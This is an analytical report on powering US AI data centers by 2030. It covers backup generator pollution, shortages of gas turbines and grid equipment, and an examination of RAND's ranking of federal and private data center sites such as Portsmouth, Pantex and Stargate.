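Air pollution is a more serious problem. An environmental engineer writing in The Laconia Daily Sun criticized the proposal to use backup generators more widely. Earthjustice, in *AI data centers are trying to avoid accountability*, opposes a proposed EPA rule that it says would let data centers' backup generators avoid clean air rules. Freedman (2026), in *Data center backup power contributes to health risks*, reported similar concerns from the Environmental Protection Network about weaker federal oversight of on-site generators.

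The harm depends heavily on how long the generators run. Clean Energy Group (2026) cites a study that linked emissions from gas turbines at one Virginia data center to as many as 33 premature deaths over five years. Those turbines were for on-site generation rather than emergency backup, so the study is a poor guide to the effects of running backup generators for 44 hours a year. But backup generators would often run on the hottest days, when smog is already bad, and in places like Northern Virginia thousands would start together.

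Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warn in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* that data centers could rely on diesel more regularly. They work for Inlyte Energy, a battery company that could benefit from a move away from diesel, but batteries suit most of the cuts in the Duke study, which last about two hours on average. TechRepublic reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. A strict limit on generator hours would reserve diesel for the rare longer cuts.

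Fuel also matters most during those longer events. Enchanted Rock's *Unlocking Grid Reliability* notes that disasters can interrupt diesel deliveries, leaving data centers across a region to compete for the same fuel. A site with 50 hours of diesel could get through Hare's longest cut three times without a delivery. Gas generators don't need trucks, but their pipelines can lose pressure in a severe cold snap, as happened in Texas in February 2021. Planners should credit backup generators with less than their full capacity, and give more credit to those with fuel stored on site.

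## Could equipment shortages hold back the new capacity?

A developer who orders a large gas turbine today will probably get it too late to open a plant by 2030. Transformers and switchgear are also in short supply, although batteries and existing plants offer quicker alternatives. The shortages are a bigger threat to the 92 to 297 GW that RAND associates with reform than to the 82 GW already planned, because developers who expect to finish by 2030 are more likely to have already ordered their equipment.

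### What RAND studied

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines the electrical equipment that AI data centers need, the weak points in its supply, and their effect on the grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. RAND warns that trouble buying critical equipment can slow projects on the public grid, behind the meter, and off the grid. The summary doesn't name that equipment, explain how RAND judged vulnerability, or estimate how many gigawatts are at risk.

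RAND also writes that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years. It attributes the risk to growing demand, so the warning explains why RAND did the study but doesn't measure equipment shortages.

Capacity estimates can easily miss equipment shortages. Dvorkin (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, points out that planners model power plants, storage, lines and demand explicitly but often assume that transformers, inverters and similar equipment are readily available. RAND's 82 GW estimate may be too high because its completion rates come from past projects, many of them finished before turbines became so scarce.

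### Why factories can't expand quickly

In a gas plant, a turbine burns fuel to spin a generator. A transformer raises the voltage so that less energy is lost in transmission, and other transformers lower it near the customer. Switchgear, which consists of breakers and switches, cuts off the current if something fails, so engineers can't safely turn on a plant or a data center without it. Batteries need inverters to convert their direct current to the grid's alternating current.

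GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most large gas turbines. They depend on a small group of suppliers for castings and forgings, the heavy metal parts that must withstand extreme heat and stress. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that the parts for its planned 2028 output increase would arrive in 2027. It also began hiring workers about a year before its latest expansion so they could train alongside experienced staff.

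Reliance on imports could also limit the supply of equipment. Manufacturers coat the hottest turbine parts with ceramics containing yttrium, and *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) links the rush to buy turbines to American reliance on yttrium from China. Large transformers need a special magnetic steel that few mills produce, and factories usually build them to order and do much of the winding by hand.

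A shortage of one part can also delay a whole machine. Trench Group makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal tank, along with coils and measuring equipment. GE Vernova already buys from Trench and agreed in October to acquire the company, according to MarineLink's *Trench Group to Be Acquired by GE Vernova* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* that the $9 billion deal should close in late 2027. The deal will give GE Vernova more control over its supply but won't by itself increase bushing production.

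Imported equipment can also be a security risk, even when it arrives on time. According to a paper highlighted by Carnegie Mellon University, this risk is concentrated in the digital systems that control how power is generated and routed. A foreign-made inverter with remotely updated software might therefore deserve more scrutiny than a steel transformer core, even though the core could cause a longer delay.

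### The wait for a gas turbine

GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines under contract in July 2026. Firm orders made up 53 GW, and the other 63 GW was slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule. The company expected to have at least 125 GW under contract by the end of the year, which would leave it mostly sold out through 2030 and more than half sold out for 2031.

| Manufacturer | Turbines on order in mid-2026 | Delivery | Expansion |
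|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW, plus 63 GW reserved | Contracts extend into 2031 | From 20 GW a year now to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Three years or more | Factory expansion under way |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of its largest turbines | – | Factory expansion under way |

Jaffe (2026) reports the order totals for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) reports Siemens Energy's delivery time, and Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports Mitsubishi's expansion.

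GE Vernova's claim to be nearly sold out fits its production plans. If output in 2029 falls between the targets for 2028 and 2030, the company will make about 100 GW from 2027 through 2030. Contracts for 125 GW would use all of that and most of its 2031 output. But reservations make up about half of the current total, and some of those customers may never build.

Siemens Energy expected its orders and reservations to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, according to S&P Global. Adding GE Vernova's contracts and Mitsubishi's orders gives about 240 to 250 GW. The research firm Wood Mackenzie puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). The three companies' commitments therefore equal roughly four years of global production.

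Other estimates of the wait for new customers are longer than Siemens Energy's three years. *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that new US orders take about six years on average. The Wood Mackenzie analyst who gave that figure also said buyers were mainly discussing delivery in 2030 or 2031, which is only four or five years away. *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) puts delivery in 2032. Four to six years is a reasonable range for planning, with three as the best case.

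Prices have risen too. GE Vernova's turbine orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20 percent more per kilowatt than those in late 2025. Part of the increase came from customers buying more of its smaller turbines, which cost more per kilowatt. The company expected the premium to be somewhat below 20 percent in the second half of the year.

Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, gives prices of $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt for new turbines, $1.5 million to $1.7 million for used ones in good condition, and about $1.3 million for refurbished ones. A pair of used 14.5 MW turbines recently sold for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive.

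Higher prices will deter few AI companies. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that a data center brings in $8 million of revenue per megawatt each year, so an extra $500,000 per megawatt would cost it about three weeks of revenue. A utility that has to justify its spending to regulators can't bid so freely. Even so, data centers account for only about 20 percent of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract.

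The rush to order turbines shows early signs of easing. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on October 28 that turbine orders and reservations had slowed, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026). The slowdown may only reflect buyers' reluctance to commit to deliveries five or six years away. Fewer new orders won't free up turbines for delivery in 2029 unless existing customers also cancel. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market, and the added competition should eventually help.

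### Transformers, switchgear and batteries

GE Vernova's accounts give a rough idea of the wait for grid equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, its electrification business, which sells transformers, switchgear and substations, had $42.2 billion of equipment on order and revenue of $3.9 billion. At that rate, it would take about 2.7 years to fill the orders. This estimate includes large transmission projects that take years to deliver, so a customer buying a single transformer might have a longer or shorter wait.

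The backlog grew 60 percent in a year while revenue grew 51 percent, partly because GE Vernova bought the transformer maker Prolec GE. The company is therefore slowly falling behind. Customers are also paying more. The profit margin in this business was 18.4 percent in the second quarter, up seven percentage points from a year earlier, which GE Vernova attributed partly to higher prices.

Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50 percent by 2030. GE Vernova is using factories abroad to fill $800 million of US transformer orders from the first half of 2026. Importing transformers should shorten the wait, but it exposes buyers to tariffs and shipping delays.

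Switchgear output is growing faster. GE Vernova expected to ship about 10,500 units of one common type in 2026, up 17 percent from 9,000 in 2025. But data centers ordered more than $5 billion of the company's electrical equipment of all kinds in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025.

New transformer designs probably won't help much before 2030. GE Vernova has built a 5 MW prototype of a solid-state transformer, which uses electronics to control voltage, and expects the first orders in 2027 at the earliest. A 1 GW data center would need 200 transformers of that size.

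Batteries are the easiest way to add dependable capacity quickly because developers can build them in about two years. The main risk is trade policy, since most lithium-ion cells come from China. Large battery projects also need inverters, switchgear and usually a transformer, so they can open late even when cells are cheap and plentiful.

### A gas plant without a turbine

Suppose a developer gets a permit and a grid connection agreement for a gas plant in July 2027, and only then orders a turbine. Strazik says a large turbine can need 18 months of work on site after it leaves the factory. The table shows when the plant could open.

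| Turbine ordered in July 2027 | Delivery | Work on site | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine, at Siemens Energy's minimum wait | Mid-2030 | 18 months | Early 2032 |
| Large turbine, in one of GE Vernova's last slots for 2031 | Late 2031 | 18 months | Mid-2033 |
| Large turbine, at the six-year US average | Mid-2033 | 18 months | Early 2035 |
| Smaller jet-derived turbine, delivered two years before the GE Vernova slot | Late 2029 | 6 months | Mid-2030 |

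None of the large turbines would be running by the end of 2030. To open a plant by then, a developer would need the turbine on site by about June 2029. Even with a three-year wait for delivery, the developer would have to order it by June 2026, a year before getting the permit.

The fourth option is an aeroderivative turbine, a smaller machine based on a jet engine. The two-year head start comes from an example Strazik gave investors, so the developer can't count on getting an aeroderivative that soon. GE Vernova received orders for 61 aeroderivatives in the second quarter of 2026, more than the 52 for large turbines, and demand could lengthen that wait too.

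A developer who reserved a turbine in 2025 is in a much better position. GE Vernova won't turn a reservation into a firm order until the customer has a realistic schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor, so a faster permit or grid connection could bring the project's opening date forward. How much gas capacity reforms can add by 2030 therefore depends mostly on how many American projects have reserved turbines but are still waiting for approval.

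### Bridge power

Some data centers start with off-grid power instead of waiting for the grid. RAND calls this bridge power because it typically supplies a data center until a permanent source is ready. Strazik describes customers who install aeroderivative turbines first and replace or supplement them with large ones in the early 2030s, when construction contractors are available.

Other companies are buying used turbines or looking for different equipment. Robb reports that some are turning to packaged boilers, which arrive largely assembled and make steam to drive a turbine. They usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a modern gas plant, but a data center's owner may accept the higher fuel bill if the center would otherwise stay closed.

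A data center usually needs more generators if it runs without the grid. Suppose an off-grid 100 MW data center uses 25 MW turbines. It needs four to run at full power and perhaps two more in case one breaks down while another is out for maintenance, for a total of 150 MW. On the public grid, where customers share a reserve, meeting the same demand takes about 115 MW of dependable capacity. Off-grid power therefore avoids the interconnection queue but makes the shortage of generating equipment worse.

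The same limit applies to on-site power in general. *The Biggest AI Infrastructure Challenge Is a Power Struggle* (Jhaveri, 2026) presents behind-the-meter power as a way around overloaded transmission lines, but this option is open only to companies that can get the turbines, fuel cells or batteries.

Bridge power doesn't add to net available capacity while the data center remains off-grid. Once the site connects, its generators could stay as backup and count as supplemental generation. If the owner moves them to another new data center, the grid takes on the first site's demand without any added backup.

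### Reforms that need little new equipment

Supplemental generation depends least on scarce equipment if it comes from generators that data centers already own. Changing the generators' permits and paying owners to run them requires no new turbines. Data centers that shift or pause computing may need only software. The high end of RAND's range is more vulnerable to shortages because it probably includes new on-site equipment.

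Dynamic line ratings need little more than sensors and software, but they are expected to add only 0 to 7+ GW. Surplus interconnection needs more equipment. A battery that shares a solar farm's grid connection can use much of the existing substation, but it still needs cells and inverters.

How soon a generator replacement project can open depends on what replaces the old plant. A battery project could open within a few years. With a new gas plant, a connection that is ready to use would sit idle while the developer waited for a turbine.

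Faster permitting is the option most vulnerable to equipment shortages, because nearly all of its 16 to 54 GW would come from new plants. Reaching the high end would require 68 GW of gas plants, which would use about a year of the world's turbine production.

This supports the advice of Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues to make better use of existing plants and lines. Delaying half of the scheduled gas and coal closures would keep 22 GW available and mainly require repairs and spare parts. Adding the low estimate of 11 GW from supplemental generation brings the total to 33 GW, about two-thirds of the 50 GW shortfall under Berkeley Lab's main forecast.

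## Which data center sites did RAND rate highest, and how?

RAND compared 22 sites and rated three highest: the Stargate campus and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. It found moderate potential at most of the others. The ranking has been a poor guide to where developers later chose to build. The largest project from the Department of Energy's program for data centers on its land is a planned 10 GW campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, which RAND researchers had called a medium-potential site.

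### Five categories and 22 sites

RAND assessed 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants. RAND names five categories in its summary but gives no criteria, scores or weights. The table lists questions that such categories normally cover, but RAND's own questions may differ.

| Category | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | How much dependable power could nearby plants provide by 2030? |
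| Energy system | Can the lines and substations deliver it? |
| Supporting infrastructure | Does the site have water, roads, pipelines and fiber-optic cables? |
| Environmental factors | Is the land contaminated, short of water or home to protected species? |
| Governance and community | Who has to approve the project, and do residents want it? |

Most of the sites come from a federal program that predates the ranking. The Department of Energy announced 16 candidate sites in April 2025 in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), and hoped to have data centers running by the end of 2027. RAND sent the department comments on the program that May in *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025). RAND later assessed 17 department sites, so it must have added one or split one in two.

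According to Datacenter Dynamics' *US DOE identifies 16 sites on federal land*, the department gave exact locations, grid availability and water capacity for some sites but vaguer information for others. If RAND relied on these entries, a moderate rating could mean that a site's conditions were average or that there was too little published information to justify a better rating.

The usual way to combine ratings in several categories is a weighted average:

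$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\,s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is a site's score in category $k$, and $w_k$ is that category's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. RAND may have used another method, but most of the problems with a weighted average also apply to the alternatives.

### Why these three?

RAND almost certainly assessed the Abilene, Texas, campus of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Construction had already begun there, so the developer had settled most questions about land, permits and power. Abilene is also in ERCOT, the grid region with most of the planned new capacity.

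That advantage doesn't explain Pantex's good energy rating. The plant is near Amarillo in the Texas Panhandle, where the main utility belongs to SPP, the grid region of the central plains that also includes Kansas City. The Duke University study found room in SPP for as much flexible new demand as in ERCOT, although SPP is a smaller grid. This finding gives some independent support to a good energy rating at both sites.

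RCR Wireless' *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* also describes a possible site of about 380 acres at Pantex and another 5,700 acres there that Texas Tech University owns and the federal government leases. The department thought 110 acres at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, could hold a 1 GW data center. At that density, the 380-acre Pantex site would hold about 3.5 GW, though on-site power plants would take up some of the space.

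The Kansas City campus makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons. It is in a large metropolitan area, so roads, cables, utilities and skilled workers are close by. RAND considers reusing existing infrastructure the key to meeting AI's power needs sustainably, which would favor a site like this. Its likely weaknesses are scarce land and many neighbors.

### Portsmouth, category by category

Portsmouth is a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, in the part of Ohio that belongs to PJM. In December 2025, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues suggested that investment by the Department of Energy could raise the site's potential from medium to high. Three months later the department announced a partnership there with the Japanese company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio.

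The table shows illustrative scores, from 1 to 5, for Portsmouth in each of RAND's five categories, before and after the planned investment. The scores aren't RAND's.

| Category | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 2 | 4 | PJM is short of capacity; developer plans 10 GW of plants |
| Energy system | 3 | 5 | Existing lines, plus $4.2 billion of new ones |
| Supporting infrastructure | 4 | 4 | Water, land and transport routes |
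| Environmental factors | 2 | 2 | Radioactive and other contamination |
| Governance and community | 3 | 3 | Federal support, but many complaints from residents |
| Average, with equal weights | 2.8 | 3.6 | |

If "moderate" means an average score of 2.5 to 3.5, the investment barely moves Portsmouth into the high group. Lowering the community score by one point would bring the average down to 3.4 and make the site moderate again, so a site's label can depend on a single judgment about how much local opposition matters.

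The energy scores rise because of an unusually large construction plan. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy plans to build 10 GW of generation, including 9.2 GW of gas plants, for a 10 GW data center development, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* adds that the project includes 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage in use on the American grid.

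Energy supply gets a 4 instead of a 5 because the plants may not meet the campus's peak demand. At PJM's accreditation value of 79 percent, 9.2 GW of gas counts as 7.3 GW. Crediting the other 0.8 GW in full brings the total to 8.1 GW. With a 15 percent reserve, that can serve about 7 GW of demand, but a campus drawing the full 10 GW would need 11.5 GW. SB Energy has promised to make excess generation available to the grid, but there may be none on a hot August evening. Data centers often draw much less than they request, so the planned supply could still be enough.

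Contamination keeps the environmental score low. Forster (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the federal land has been undergoing an extensive cleanup. SB Energy has applied to fill streams and wetlands on just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, where it would build data centers and power plants. OpenAI says the cooling systems will recirculate their water, which should make water supply less of a problem.

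The community score could turn out high or low. On November 24, 2026, about 100 people filled a public meeting on the terms that Pike County is negotiating with SB Energy. The draft terms, which aren't binding, would bring local governments and organizations $3 billion to $4 billion, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). Residents also voiced frustrations and concerns at the meeting.

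Most of the improvement will also come close to 2030 or after it. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW as SB Energy builds it over six years, ending in 2032. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and run mainly on power from the existing grid. If the rest followed at a steady pace and the gas turbines arrived on time, about 4.4 GW would be running in 2030. A fair score for 2030 would therefore fall between the two columns.

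### Would other weights change the order?

They easily could. Suppose one site has excellent power but a poor environmental and community record, while another is decent at everything.

| | Supply | System | Infrastructure | Environment | Community | Equal weights | 70% of weight on energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-rich site | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.85 |
| All-round site | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

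The all-round site scores higher when all categories have equal weight, but the power-rich site scores higher when the two energy categories get 70 percent of the weight, split evenly between them. The power-rich site moves ahead when the energy categories' combined share passes about 53 percent.

Even with equal weights, energy's share of the score depends on how the categories are defined. Two of RAND's five categories concern energy, so equal weights would give it 40 percent. It would get only 25 percent under the consulting firm ICF's four areas, which are energy infrastructure, fiber networks, environmental requirements, and regulation and policy. But ICF doesn't recommend equal weights, according to the American Public Power Association. ICF says energy typically matters most, since projects without a favorable supply and grid don't go ahead.

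The Army, which is offering private companies land on nine bases, has gone further and will discard any proposal for a data center without a power plant (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). It will consider power plants without data centers.

Researchers at Cornell University put more weight on the environment than RAND does. They favor regions with plenty of water, clean-energy potential and stable grids, according to Built In's *Are We Building AI Data Centers in the Wrong Places?* Giving water more weight would probably lower the ratings of Stargate and Pantex, both in dry parts of Texas, and raise the rating of Kansas City, on the Missouri River. Cooling systems that reuse water weaken the case for weighting it so heavily.

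RAND's summary doesn't show whether the top three sites scored far above the others. If the third was only slightly ahead of the fourth, a small change in the weights could have switched their order.

### Can a good average hide a fatal flaw?

In a weighted average, a high score in one category can offset a low score in another, but a site's strengths can't always make up for its weaknesses in practice. For example, Sandia National Laboratories offered two sites of roughly nine acres each. At Argonne's density, nine acres would hold about 80 MW, so neither site would have room for a 1 GW data center, even with cheap power and local support.

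A site that scores 5 in four categories and 1 in the last has an equal-weighted average of 4.2, higher than Portsmouth's even after the planned investment. Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root, which penalizes low scores more, still gives 3.6. A safer method is to set minimum requirements first, such as enough land and a grid connection by 2030, and rank only the sites that meet them. RAND may have done this, since it acknowledges that "no single site is without trade-offs".

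At Pantex, possible fatal flaws include safety and security. Workers there assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and the plant is a center for manufacturing high explosives. If safety rules kept data centers away from part of the land, that part would be unusable regardless of how much spare power was available.

Some problems rule out building only within the site's boundary. At Portsmouth, only two of the 17 planned data centers are on the federal reservation. SB Energy can avoid much of the contamination by putting the other 15 on private land, while still using the new lines and power plants. But it gives up some of the benefit of dealing with a single federal landlord, so the project needs more cooperation from the state and county. RAND's site scores are therefore more useful for describing an area than for judging a particular piece of land.

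### A construction site against open land

Comparing Stargate with undeveloped federal land mixes the question of where a data center is likely to succeed with the question of where new investment would make the most difference. A campus under construction will rate well on likely success because its developer has already found power, land and approvals. Its high rating is a useful check that the framework can identify a workable site, but it is little help to an official deciding where to build next.

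Suppose a 1 GW campus under construction has a 95 percent chance of being finished. Government help can raise its expected capacity by at most 0.05 GW. A new power line that raises an undeveloped 1 GW site's chance from 30 to 60 percent would add 0.3 GW of expected capacity. The undeveloped site therefore ranks first by the value of new investment, even though the campus ranks first by chance of success.

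Starting construction also protects a project from later rule changes. Industrial Info Resources predicted in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* that a new moratorium on data center approvals in Texas would have little effect on work already under way. A new project on open land in Texas could be much more exposed. RAND published its ranking in March 2026, so it may rate undeveloped Texas land too highly on governance.

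It would have been clearer to rank existing campuses separately, with a score for how much they could still expand.

### Old power plants: Rockport and Wansley

In their advice to the Department of Energy, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues treated the Rockport coal plant in Indiana mainly as a source of supply. They estimated 4.2 GW of firm capacity there by 2030, which would be enough for about 3.7 GW of peak demand with a 15 percent reserve. Data centers using that power could be elsewhere in the region if transmission lines could reach them.

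Rockport's two coal units can generate about 2.6 GW, so even if they stayed open, the other 1.6 GW of the 4.2 GW would have to come from new plants, which might need a larger grid connection. If those plants burned gas, their owner would probably need to have ordered the turbines already. Batteries would be easier to finish by 2030. The 2.6 GW would add to RAND's 82 GW only to the extent that RAND had assumed the coal units would close.

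Wansley, a closed coal plant in Georgia, was the other medium-potential site that the researchers thought department investment could raise to high. A closed plant can leave behind land, water supplies and strong power lines, but its grid connection is valuable only if the owner still holds the rights to it. New plants would also have to replace the lost generation before the site could support a large data center, so Wansley probably needs investment in power supply more than in infrastructure.

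### What companies have built, leased or dropped

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first four sites to develop, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. None of them is in the top three of RAND's ranking, which was published eight months later.

| Site | RAND's view | Position by late 2026 |
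|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Texas | Among the highest | Leads active data center construction in Texas |
| Pantex, Texas | Among the highest | Private campus planned next door, with a 222 MW first phase |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Among the highest | Not one of the department's current priorities |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Medium, could become high | 10 GW planned, about 8 GW of it for OpenAI |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Outside the top three | Partnership signed for up to 1.8 GW, complete in 2032 |
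| Savannah River, South Carolina | Outside the top three | Lease talks for a 1 GW data center |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Outside the top three | Department turned down proposals for now |

The campus next to Pantex is the developer Fermi America's Project Matador. *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (Bleeker, 2026) reported in August that the company had found its first major customer but was under pressure to raise cash. The chipmaker AMD has since agreed to provide credit support for the first data center, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026).

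*Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a framework agreement for 2.6 GW of power, nearly 12 times the computing load of the first phase of Fermi's Project Matador. Fermi has also applied to build four nuclear reactors there, but they are very unlikely to produce power by 2030, because the federal regulator was still taking comments on their environmental effects in November, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). The project supports RAND's view that the area is attractive, but so far there is firm evidence for only hundreds of megawatts, not several gigawatts.

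At Paducah, another former uranium enrichment site, NextEra Energy and its partners plan a $100 billion complex with gas plants and batteries. Its computing capacity would be about 1.2 GW, according to Tamborrino (2026) in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. The agreement at Savannah River is less advanced. The department has picked Amentum to negotiate a lease, but this isn't a final award, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The site would have about 2 GW of on-site generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear. That is twice the size of the data center, so Savannah River has a better chance than Portsmouth of supplying the grid at peak demand, unless the nuclear plants replace the gas ones.

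A site's quality may have little to do with whether it gets a data center, as Oak Ridge shows. An Energy Department spokesman told Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Paducah all had suitable land, water, transmission and transport. But the department turned down the Oak Ridge proposals so it could concentrate on signing leases at the other two. The surrounding counties were introducing two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge, and the department didn't give them as a reason.

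The plans for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River total 12.8 GW, and none of these sites is in RAND's top three. That is a reason not to use the ranking to predict where companies will build. The mismatch is partly due to money that nobody doing a site study could have foreseen, such as the Japanese funding for Portsmouth. RAND also estimated what each site could support by 2030, and both Portsmouth and Paducah are due to be finished in 2032. If turbines or power lines arrive late, most of their capacity could come after 2030, while Stargate is already under construction.
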